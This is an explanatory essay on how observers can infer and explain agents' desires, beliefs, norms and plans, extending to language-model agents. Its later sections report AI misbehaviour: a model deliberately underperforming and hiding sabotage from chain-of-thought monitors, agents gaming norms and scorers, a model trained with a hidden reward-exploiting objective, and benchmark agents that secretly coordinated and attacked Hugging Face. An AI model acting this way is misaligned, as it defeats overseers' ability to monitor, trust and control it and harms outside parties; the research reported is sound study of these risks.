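A desire in a policy graph needs an action that fulfils it, such as docking to recharge. No single action fulfils "Make no noise after ten", because the robot can comply by mopping, recharging or standing still, and it never finishes complying. This is a *maintenance* goal, which the agent has to keep satisfied, whereas an *achievement* goal ends once the agent reaches it. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff) gives a single account of how agents adopt, pursue and drop the various types of goal.

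Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues mention maintenance desires and negative ones, such as not staying in certain states. They do not formalise either kind, but call the extension easy. A formula would be fairly easy to write. The observer would calculate the probability that the agent gets through a given period without a violation, instead of the probability that it will eventually do something. The definition has to specify the period because the probability depends on its length. If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a forbidden noise at each step, it has about a 90% chance of staying silent for 100 steps and about a 37% chance for 1,000 steps. Over an unlimited period, it is certain to break the rule.

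Interpreting the number would be harder, since a robot with a dead battery would also score 100%. The traffic-light example from the same preprint has this problem. The agent never goes up on red, where it would lose points, or on yellow, where it would not, so the graph records a probability of zero for both. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to know whether the agent would go up on red if there were no penalty, which the graph cannot show.

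Observers can sometimes turn a norm into an action, as Montese and colleagues did by listing "brake or stop near a stop sign" as a desire. Drivers fulfilled the intention 83.6% of the time, and the researchers suspect that most of the remainder were "rolling" stops, in which a driver checks the road without slowing down properly. But once compliance is a desire, the software can only explain the braking as a way to stop at the sign. It cannot represent that the driver was in a hurry and would have driven on if there had been no sign.

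An observer has a better chance of detecting a norm's effect when the norm applies only part of the time. If the robot vacuums a dirty hall 60% of the time before ten and never afterwards, it evidently can vacuum and often wants to, but something about the hour stops it. The cause could still be the owner going to bed rather than a norm. If a norm is always in force, the observer can't make this comparison.

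### Learning to get round a norm

Agents that learn by trial and error can learn norms from penalties, but nobody can then inspect what they have learnt. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines a learner with a supervisor whose reasoning people can inspect. The norms are explicit, and artificial advisers representing people with a stake in the agent's conduct argue about whether a norm applies in the present situation. One argument may establish an exception, and another may defeat it. The learner then adjusts its policy to the supervisor's judgements. Writing all these arguments by hand would take too long, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

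The thesis reports tests of each component, including versions of a simulated taxi task in which Alcaraz tracked the reward and the number of violations during training. The design helps with explanation because the supervisor can give the reasons why a norm did or did not apply. However, those reasons explain only the supervisor's verdict. The policy that responds to the verdict is still learnt, and the supervisor has no record of what the agent would have done without that verdict.

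Alcaraz also identifies a fault called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms much as other learners game their rewards. One way to do this is to bring about an exception to a norm. Suppose the rule against late noise does not apply when the owner is awake. A robot that wants to vacuum at eleven could play its start-up chime outside the bedroom, wait for the light to come on and then start vacuuming. If asked why it ignored the norm, it could truthfully reply that the norm did not apply. The owner would also need to know whether the robot woke him, and whether it did so to avoid the norm.

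### Conflicts, knowing violations and fear

When an agent can't obey every norm, it can use penalties to choose which to break, but its choice may not match the designer's priorities. Merhout and Inclezan set the penalty for an understaffed shift at five points plus one for each missing nurse, and the penalty for ignoring a nurse's preference at three, because understaffing is the greater threat to the hospital. If the program adds these up, leaving a shift one nurse short carries a penalty of six points and ignoring three nurses' preferences carries nine, so it would leave the shift short. An explanation should therefore name both the norm the agent followed and the one it broke, with the penalty for breaking each.

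An explanation should also distinguish a knowing violation from an ignorant one. A robot that breaks a rule by vacuuming at eleven may have a slow clock, may never have heard of the rule, or may have weighed the rule and decided that a clean hall was worth breaking it.

Compliance is no easier to interpret, because a robot may keep quiet from fear of a sanction or because it accepts the norm. To attribute compliance to fear, one has to know which norm a sanction belongs to. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) traces this link to an earlier logic that labelled each violation with the number of the norm it broke. The link does not reveal the agent's motive, but the owner could look for that by changing one thing at a time, as in the test for intentions that holds an outcome fixed:

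| Why the robot is quiet after ten | Owner cancels the sanction | Owner lifts the norm as well | Owner also orders it to vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fears the sanction | Vacuums | Vacuums | Vacuums |
| It accepts the norm | Quiet | Vacuums | Vacuums |
| It does not want to vacuum | Quiet | Quiet | Vacuums |
| It cannot vacuum | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |

In the first two rows, the norm or its sanction made the robot give up a desire. The test assumes that the robot follows orders, learns of each change and believes it. A robot that suspects a trick will stay quiet whatever its motive.

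It also assumes that the robot reconsiders when the rules change, which many trained agents do not. If penalties during training taught a robot never to vacuum after ten, and its policy is now fixed, cancelling the penalty will not change its behaviour. Lifting the norm will not change it either, unless the policy takes the norm as an input. The robot will appear not to want to vacuum after ten, and if desires are defined as dispositions, it does not want to. The norm shaped the robot's desires during training, so only someone who knows how the training went can report the norm's role.

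## Can an explanation account for what the agent believes, including about other agents?

A robot that vacuums at eleven at night may not know the rule against noise, and a car that speeds past a school may not have detected the school. A good explanation would mention what each agent believed or did not know. A BDI agent can look up its own beliefs, but someone observing an opaque agent has only their own evidence and can easily mistake it for what the agent believes.

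Readers can easily mistake the probabilities in a policy graph for the agent's beliefs. Suppose a graph records that the hall door was open on 90 of the 100 mornings when the robot drove towards it. The software can report that driving forward leads to the hall with probability 0.9 and cite those mornings as evidence. But the figure describes what the observer saw. The robot may expect the door to be open every time, or it may have learnt to drive forward without representing the door at all. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) makes the same distinction with the example of a father collecting a present. An all-knowing outsider can verify that the present is at a certain post office, but the father, who has to make the plan, cannot.

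### The cost of assuming that the agent knows

Suppose coffee and tea have swapped rooms. An agent wants coffee with probability 0.8 and tea otherwise, and whichever drink it wants, there is a 0.3 chance that it doesn't know about the swap. It goes straight to the room where it expects to find its drink.

| | Knows about the swap (0.7) | Missed the swap (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee (0.8) | Enters the coffee room: 0.56 | Enters the tea room: 0.24 |
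| Wants tea (0.2) | Enters the tea room: 0.14 | Enters the coffee room: 0.06 |

The agent enters the room that now holds tea. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it wants coffee is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%, although an observer who assumed that it knew about the swap would conclude that it wants tea. The chance that it missed the swap has risen from 30% to about 63%, because an agent that wants coffee would enter this room only by mistake. The observer therefore has to infer the desire and the belief together.

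It is safer to assume that the agent is informed when mistakes are rare. If the agent had a 5% chance of missing the swap, the chance that it wanted coffee would be about 17%. If it had a 20% chance of missing the swap, it would be equally likely to have wanted either drink.

If the agent sees the tea and turns round, it probably wanted coffee. A policy graph could also capture this. In 1,000 visits, the agent would enter the tea room about 380 times but want tea on only 140 of them, so the graph would show that entering the room is a poor sign of wanting tea. It would not explain why the agent entered the other 240 times, because no predicate describes what the agent thought was in the room.

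### Bayesian theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to model another agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed that people infer beliefs and desires jointly, much as in the calculation above. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a fuller version of the model.

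In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck parked nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. People explain his walk by judging that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although that truck is not in the scene.

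The model reaches this answer by asking how likely the student's action would be under each combination of beliefs and desires:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D the agent's desires, P what it perceives and S the situation. B stands for its beliefs before (B₀) and after (B₁) it looks. Read from right to left, the four terms are:

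1. how likely the initial beliefs, desires and situation were to begin with
2. what the agent would see from where it stands
3. how it would revise its beliefs after seeing this
4. how likely it would then be to act as it did.

For the last term, the model assumes that the agent plans sensibly, receives a small penalty for each step and occasionally makes mistakes, with probabilities given by the Boltzmann formula.

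In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations and rated the student's desires and initial beliefs. In the second, 176 people saw the path of someone looking for his favourite food cart and inferred where three hidden carts stood. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
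|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second model makes the same assumption as the observer who thought the agent wanted tea. It failed completely on beliefs and did worse than the full model on desires. The movement-based model did as well as the full model on beliefs, but Baker and colleagues had to fit its weights separately for each kind of judgement, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters.

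These results are good evidence about how people reason, but they do not show that people reason correctly, since the animated student had no real beliefs to compare with the answers. The setup and analysis also favored the model, because the display showed participants what the student could see, and the analysis left out five other animations in which the student's path did not fit that of a rational agent.

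The second term in the formula may lead to errors when the agent is a real machine. The model assumes that an agent registers everything in its line of sight, but a car's camera can record a pedestrian whom its software fails to recognise. An observer who relied on the model would then wrongly conclude that the car knew about the pedestrian and didn't care.

### Plans that rest on false beliefs

Plan recognition means working out an agent's goals and plans from its actions. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), most methods assume that the agent does not know anyone is modelling it. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds an explicit account of what the observer believes and what the observer thinks the observed agent believes. In the paper's logic, an agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers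 possible. If the statement is true in some and false in others, the agent is unsure.

In one example, Alice buys a cake for a party but sets off for the wrong address. She believes her plan will get the cake to the party, but an observer believes it won't. Shvo and colleagues call such a plan *ill-formed*. A plan is *incoherent* if it would fail according to both the observer's beliefs and the beliefs the observer attributes to the actor, as when Alice buys the cake and throws it away. If Alice's plan is ill-formed, a helpful observer should give her the right address. If it seems incoherent, the observer has probably misunderstood her and should ask.

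The method can also recognise goals that concern what someone knows. For example, if Alice hides the cake in a dark bag, she may want it to be at the party without Eve believing it is there. An observer who considered only the cake's location could not explain why Alice used the bag.

How well this works depends on what the observer thinks the actor believes. Shvo and colleagues call the observer's beliefs *adequate* if, for every candidate goal and every plan that fits the observations, the observer is right about whether the actor believes the plan would achieve the goal. They prove that when the observer's beliefs are adequate, a plan that makes sense to the actor never looks incoherent to the observer.

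An observer cannot check adequacy without already knowing the agent's beliefs, and a plan that looks coherent does not prove adequacy. In the coffee example, an observer who assumes the agent is informed finds that a trip to the tea room makes no sense if the agent wants coffee but does if it wants tea. The observer therefore sees nothing wrong and has no reason to ask.

Two papers by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* and *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, deal with correcting such errors. Both start with agents that disagree about whether a plan will work because some of them hold false beliefs about its conditions.

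### Reasoning back from an action

An agent can also ask which facts would explain what another agent did. Logicians call this *abduction*. The card game Hanabi is a popular test because the players cooperate and can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5. Suppose the red stack has reached 3, and Alice spends one of the team's few hints on telling Cathy which of her cards is red. Cathy can reason as follows:

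1. She takes Alice's point of view. Alice can see the card.
2. She recalls the rule she thinks Alice follows, which is to point out a card that is ready to play.
3. She looks for a missing fact that would make Alice apply the rule. The card must be a red 4.
4. She checks this against what she knows, and would reject it if every red 4 were already on the discard pile.

Cathy has used Alice to learn something she could not see for herself. If several explanations remain after the last step, a cautious player acts only when they all support the same move.

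The rule in the second step is the weak point. If Alice follows a different convention, Cathy will infer the wrong card. Similarly, someone who doesn't know where the coffee is could follow a colleague who always drinks it and end up in the tea room because the colleague didn't know about the swap.

### Newer methods

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reports that researchers settled on a standard design for BDI but have not done so for theory of mind. Many recent systems use a language model as the observer. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) lists several, including SimToM, which prompts a language model in two stages and filters information by the other agent's perspective. Another, ToM-agent, guesses its conversation partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, and records its confidence in each guess separately.

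That separation helps in explanations because an observer's doubt is easy to confuse with the agent's. In the coffee example, the agent may be certain that the coffee is in the room it enters, while the observer is only 63% sure that the agent thinks so. It would then be wrong to explain that the agent "was 63% sure the coffee was there".

The review also includes ToMNet, a 2018 system with separate neural networks for an agent's character, its mental state and its next action. ToMNet represents the mental state as a list of numbers without labels such as "belief" or "goal". These numbers can help predict what an agent will do, but someone would have to interpret them before using them in an explanation.

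### Beliefs about beliefs

In the cooking game, HPPO often gave up a soup when its partner was near the dishes. It may have expected the partner to take a dish, or it may have learnt that such positions tend to lead to poor results. If HPPO expected the partner to act on the partner's own belief, a full explanation must include a *nested* belief, a belief about another agent's belief.

Nested beliefs multiply quickly. In a chain such as "Ann believes that Ben believes that Carl believes the coffee is in the kitchen", any of *n* agents can come first, and any agent except the previous one can come next, because "Ann believes that Ann believes it" adds nothing if agents know their own beliefs. There are therefore *n*(*n* − 1)^(*d* − 1) chains of depth *d* about a single fact.

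| Agents | Chains of depth 1 | Up to depth 2 | Up to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 105 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 910 |

Each additional fact adds as many chains as the first, and the last agent in a chain may believe the fact, disbelieve it or be unsure. Planning over all these possibilities takes a lot of computation. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) notes that the planner it uses creates an exponential number of statements when it translates a problem about beliefs into an ordinary planning problem.

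A program can save memory by working out another agent's viewpoint only when it needs it. Most explanations also need only one or two levels of nested beliefs. For example, we can explain Alice's dark bag by saying only that she did not want Eve to know about the cake. The observer still has to pick the relevant chain of beliefs from the many possible ones. The agent in Baker and colleagues' model has no beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and Baker and colleagues leave such cases to future research.

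### Explaining to another agent

An agent that explains itself has to consider what the listener already believes. Suppose the agent in the tea room wants tea and knows about the swap. A colleague who doesn't know about it sees the agent enter what he thinks is the coffee room. "I want tea" would only confuse him, because he needs to know that the rooms have changed. If he knew about the swap and only wondered which drink the agent wanted, "I want tea" would be enough.

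Persiani and Hellström, in *The Mirror Agent Model*, formalise this with two models. One describes how the agent really chooses. The other is the agent's estimate of how the listener thinks it chooses, so it is a belief about the listener's beliefs. The agent explains itself by bringing the second model closer to the first. From the things it could say, it picks the statement *o* that maximises

log P_H(π, b | *o*)

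where P_H is the probability that the listener, on hearing *o*, would assign to the agent's real intention π and belief b.

For example, suppose a listener thinks a household robot is equally likely to be fetching a sponge or going to recharge. Both plans start with going to the hall, so hearing "I am going to the hall" leaves the listener's estimate that the robot is fetching the sponge at 50%. Hearing "I am going to open the cupboard" raises it to nearly 100%. In a user study, people guessed a robot's goal after hearing a smaller share of its plan when it chose its statements by how much they revealed about its goal than when it listed its steps in order or in reverse. The most informative steps were usually those that directly achieved the goal.

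Persiani and Hellström assume that the listener's model has the same structure as the agent's and differs only in its probabilities. But people may not reason about a robot in the way the robot works. If the agent misjudges the listener's model, its explanation may leave out what the listener needs to hear.

An agent can also show its purpose through its actions. Persiani and Hellström trained agents to cross tunnels while walking on cells of a particular colour, and then rewarded them for being easy to tell apart. The agents began to avoid the other colours. At the strongest setting, their score for revealing their goal rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels they crossed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%.

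When an agent explains itself to another machine, the two may not share a vocabulary. In *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, Beaumont, Yan and Collier describe a car that brakes because it has detected a pedestrian. The car behind has not detected anyone and asks why the first car braked. If both are BDI agents written in different languages, they can exchange beliefs and goals. A BDI agent and one built from a language model may have to use more general terms, such as "wish", "constraint" and "how". They propose an *ontology*, a shared and machine-readable list of concepts, for translating between these levels of generality, but warn that translation could lose or distort meaning. For instance, the first car might tell the second only that a constraint had applied, so the second would not know to look for a pedestrian.

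Work on explanations between agents is at an early stage. *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents* (Beaumont, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the need for ways to request explanations, collect and store the material for them, and generate and communicate them. An existing prototype covers storage and retrieval but has neither a protocol for requests nor a shared representation.

### Where a belief came from

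The ladder of intentions includes the question of where an agent's beliefs came from, and nobody has a general answer for learnt beliefs. A Q-learning robot's estimate that driving to the dock is worth 0.7 may result from thousands of small adjustments. There is then no single event to cite, and listing every adjustment would be accurate but useless.

Bayesian theory of mind explains how an agent revises its beliefs but not where its initial beliefs came from. The model can infer that the student expected a Mexican food truck behind the building, but not whether he had seen it there the day before, heard about it from a friend or merely hoped it would be there.

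### Doubt and ignorance as reasons

Sometimes an agent acts because it does not know something. Suppose an agent looking for coffee would lose two minutes by entering the wrong room, and checking the sign in the corridor takes half a minute. If it thinks the coffee is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, guessing would lose it one minute on average, so it checks the sign. If it is 90% sure which room is right, guessing would lose it only 0.2 minutes on average, so it goes straight in. Its desire is the same in both cases, and it acts differently only because it is more certain in the second.

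Existing methods capture part of this. Shvo and colleagues' logic can represent a goal of finding something out, but not degrees of belief. Baker and colleagues' model does include degrees of belief, and its agent will go and look when looking helps it get lunch. But the model has no explicit goal of finding out, so it cannot distinguish "he went to see which truck was there" from "he went to get Mexican food", a distinction people readily make.

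Ignorance is harder to detect from an agent's behaviour than doubt. A self-driving car that thinks a child might run into the road would slow down. A car that is sure the road is clear and a car that has never considered whether a child might run out would both drive on at full speed, so an observer would need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Beliefs about which norms others accept

An agent may also break a norm it accepts if it thinks nobody else follows that norm. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each is willing to keep right if the other does. Each wrongly believes that the other ignores the rule, so both drive down the middle. An observer who infers norms from behaviour would conclude there is no such rule. A better explanation would cite what each robot believes about the other, and telling them both the truth might be enough to change what they do.

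Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners could not give this explanation, because they do not model who accepts which norm. Beaumont and colleagues mention that agents could one day explain departures from norms to each other, but they have not yet built agents that do so.

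## Do these methods work on agents built from language models?

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. To turn one into an agent, a developer gives it a task and a list of permitted actions, carries out each action the model writes, and adds the result to the text for the model to continue. Such an agent often writes about its aims and situation before it acts. A household robot might write, "The battery is low, so I will recharge before cleaning the bedroom." This could be the account of deliberation that a policy graph cannot give, but it explains the robot's choice only if the robot would have chosen differently without the reason it wrote down.

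### What changes

Agents built from language models get their desires from both their prompts and their training. A user may prompt an agent to clean the kitchen, while training may have left the model with dispositions that aren't in any prompt, such as a tendency to agree with whoever is reading. An observer who has read the prompt therefore knows only some of the agent's desires. Messages from other agents also arrive as text, and the model may treat them as instructions.

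Policy graphs are hard to apply to language-model agents because they need states that recur, and the state of such an agent is the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 possible ten-token texts, so an observer will almost never see the same state twice. A second language model could classify the texts using predicates such as "has failed twice" or "has orders to stop". The observer would then depend on that model's classifications, which might omit a detail that the agent acts on fifty pages later.

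Montese raises a more basic doubt, arguing that language models learn to predict the next token rather than to grasp what language means. She thinks this weakens the causal link between input and output that explanations by purpose rely on, and she leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible. The training method alone probably can't settle that question. A game-playing network learns only to raise a score, yet researchers could still find out whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

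### Voyager on the ladder of intentions

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, plays the video game Minecraft. It has the language model GPT-4 write short programs, runs them in the game and asks for corrections when they fail. It fits the ladder of intentions roughly like this:

| Level | Statements | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which action? | What is nearby, what the player carries, any error messages | The current program picks the action |
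| 2. Which program? | How the program should change to fix an error | GPT-4 writes or corrects the program |
| 3. Which task? | Which tasks have succeeded and failed so far | GPT-4, with a different prompt, proposes the next task |

Suppose Voyager makes a stone pickaxe to mine iron. It believes a wooden pickaxe would not work because an earlier attempt failed. This explanation is in ordinary language, so it is much easier to read than a Q-learning robot's estimate of 0.7.

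However, the second and third levels depend on GPT-4. We can use the ladder to identify the feedback in the prompt, but not to show that GPT-4 used it. A researcher could test this by deleting the feedback and asking for the program again. If GPT-4 would have written the same program without the feedback, perhaps because its training text contained many Minecraft guides, the feedback was not the reason. The preference for iron may also have come from those guides, in which case no statement on any level records it.

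### Language models inside a BDI agent

A designer can limit the problem by using the language model for only part of the work. Agiollo and Omicini point out that many language-model agents already keep a written description of the world that serves as a set of beliefs, although their designers don't call it one. They warn against what Alessandro Ricci and colleagues call *eliminativism*, which means dropping beliefs, desires and intentions from a design because the model seems to work without them. Ricci and colleagues favour "generative" BDI agents, in which a language model helps manage beliefs, goals and intentions but the BDI cycle remains.

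Two other designs give the language model a smaller role. In *ChatBDI* (2025), Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando use it as an interpreter between people and conventional BDI agents. In *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (2024), Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso present NatBDI, an agent that stores its beliefs and plans as sentences and uses a language model to judge whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's condition.

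| Design | What the language model does | What the agent's record can explain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBDI | Translates messages | The agent's choice, though the translation may distort the question or the answer |
| NatBDI | Judges whether a belief satisfies a plan's condition | Which plan the agent chose and which belief triggered it, but not why the model thought the belief was enough |
| Generative BDI | Helps to form beliefs, goals or intentions | What the model proposed and what happened next, but not why it proposed it |

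The filter is the most important step for explaining why the agent pursued one desire rather than another. If a programmer wrote the filter, software can report the rule that put the kitchen first, but if a language model does the filtering, the record contains only a list of options and the answer "kitchen". An investigator can still use the rest of the BDI cycle to identify which step to test and what information the model had, but the step itself remains opaque. The obvious remedy is to have the model write down its reasons.

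### Does written reasoning reveal the reason?

Many recent models write out working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether the chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, an honest account would mention it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

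An observer therefore can't conclude that something played no part in a model's answer just because the written reasoning doesn't mention it. This limitation is less serious for hard problems. Using a hint in a multiple-choice question takes little reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argue that when a model needs written steps to solve a problem, it is much harder for it to keep its purpose out of them.

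Companies rely on an agent's written reasoning when they use a second model, a *monitor*, to check it for signs of misconduct. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of *monitorability* as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra includes less of this information than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over what it writes. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

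Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding from one test that Astra may shorten its reasoning disproportionately if it learns that a monitor is present, even without instructions to evade it. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra succeeded in controlling its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol with reasoning of the same length. Forkast also reports that when Astra had instructions to hide its misbehaviour, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of it.

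OpenAI gives several reasons to be less worried. Most of the worrying results come from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI has found no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text. It infers from this that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits Emmons and colleagues' argument. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

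The last point is weaker if a monitor raised those flags by reading the models' reasoning. Suppose each model misbehaves in 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 cases from Sol but only 40 from Astra. Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra, so it may well be better behaved, but an inspector would want a count based only on actions.

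Nobody has established why monitorability fell. Forkast links it to Astra's architecture, which lets the model run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying that the company was still investigating the cause and that this kind of monitoring had "no good substitute now".

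### What a model's choices reveal

An observer can ignore the stated reasons and look at what a model chooses. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving money or saving a life. They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², chosen to reproduce the answers as closely as possible:

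P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time. If it preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of utilities would fit its preferences well.

The fit was better for larger models, and their preferences were less often circular. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and found some of the values disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It had no instruction to rank nationalities, so if the result is right, training gave it a priority that nobody intended.

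Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such measurements can depend heavily on how the question is asked. They found that models' apparent cultural values shifted with the question format, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others. In the comparison of lives, Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose one side. When Khan and colleagues let it call the two outcomes equal, much of the apparent ranking disappeared.

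The two findings are compatible. A model that is almost indifferent between two lives may lean slightly but consistently towards one when it has to choose, and a utility function fitted to many such slight leanings can imply a large exchange rate. As with Bratman's ties, the choice is real but doesn't show that the model values one life much more than the other.

An agent's measured values can shift for good reason when the context changes. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes human value systems as elastic and dependent on context. A care robot, for example, should weigh privacy differently in a bathroom than in a kitchen. But changing the order of the answers gives an agent no good reason to choose differently, so a shift caused by reordering counts against the measurement.

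A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from its behaviour. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Liu and colleagues generated situations in which two values clash, such as avoiding harm and respecting a user's autonomy. They compared models' multiple-choice answers with their free replies to a simulated user. In the free replies, the models shifted from protective values such as harmlessness towards personal ones such as autonomy. Putting a detailed ranking of values in the prompt brought the replies 14% closer to that ranking. For an inspector checking whether a model weighs values as intended, the free replies are better evidence because they are closer to what users will receive. However, the conversations were still invented, and newer models have since replaced the ones used in these studies.

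### Looking inside the network

OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that researchers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its chain of thought. One approach is to look for desires and plans in the model's internal activity and then change that activity to see what happens.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the model already represented the word "rabbit", which it then used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The represented word behaved much like an intention, because it was present before the model wrote the line and guided the words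 leading up to the ending.

The same study found that the model gave a false explanation of its own arithmetic. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learnt to explain sums from people's explanations, but learnt to do them in some other way.

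Planning a rhyme is very different from pursuing a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. Because the successful teams also had the training data, it is hard to say how much the internals helped. Another limitation is that the researchers had planted the objective themselves.

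These methods come closest to testing for a real reason, because a researcher can remove one candidate reason without changing the prompt. But they are laborious and often fail. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a single prompt is far shorter than the record of an agent that works for days.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

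In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string by using one specified flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

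In an early account relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the tasks. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the software that would mark their work.

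This reading makes sense only given a false belief that the agents held. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved in the specified way, which ExploitGym's developers estimate is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they got the flag and disqualify them. OpenAI was not running that check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks. An observer who knew this, and assumed that the agents did too, would see no reason for them to study the scorer and would probably explain their behavior as theft.

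#### The evidence

The messages support this reading. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the agents' message board was about ways to get round the scorer, and the attack developed from one of these projects. Many agents were also confident that their task was impossible, so they would have thought they were unlikely to find a solution to steal.

Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought. They took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits and had a language model label every motive each agent expressed:

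| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two labels, so the table hardly separates the two readings. The labelling model therefore also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's record for reasons other than finding a solution. If 16 of the 60 agents in the first group really belonged in the second, the second group would be larger.

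One agent's behaviour hints that the attack was only a means to an end. This agent, a leading coordinator, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the tasks, and assigned others to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

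#### How sure the investigators were

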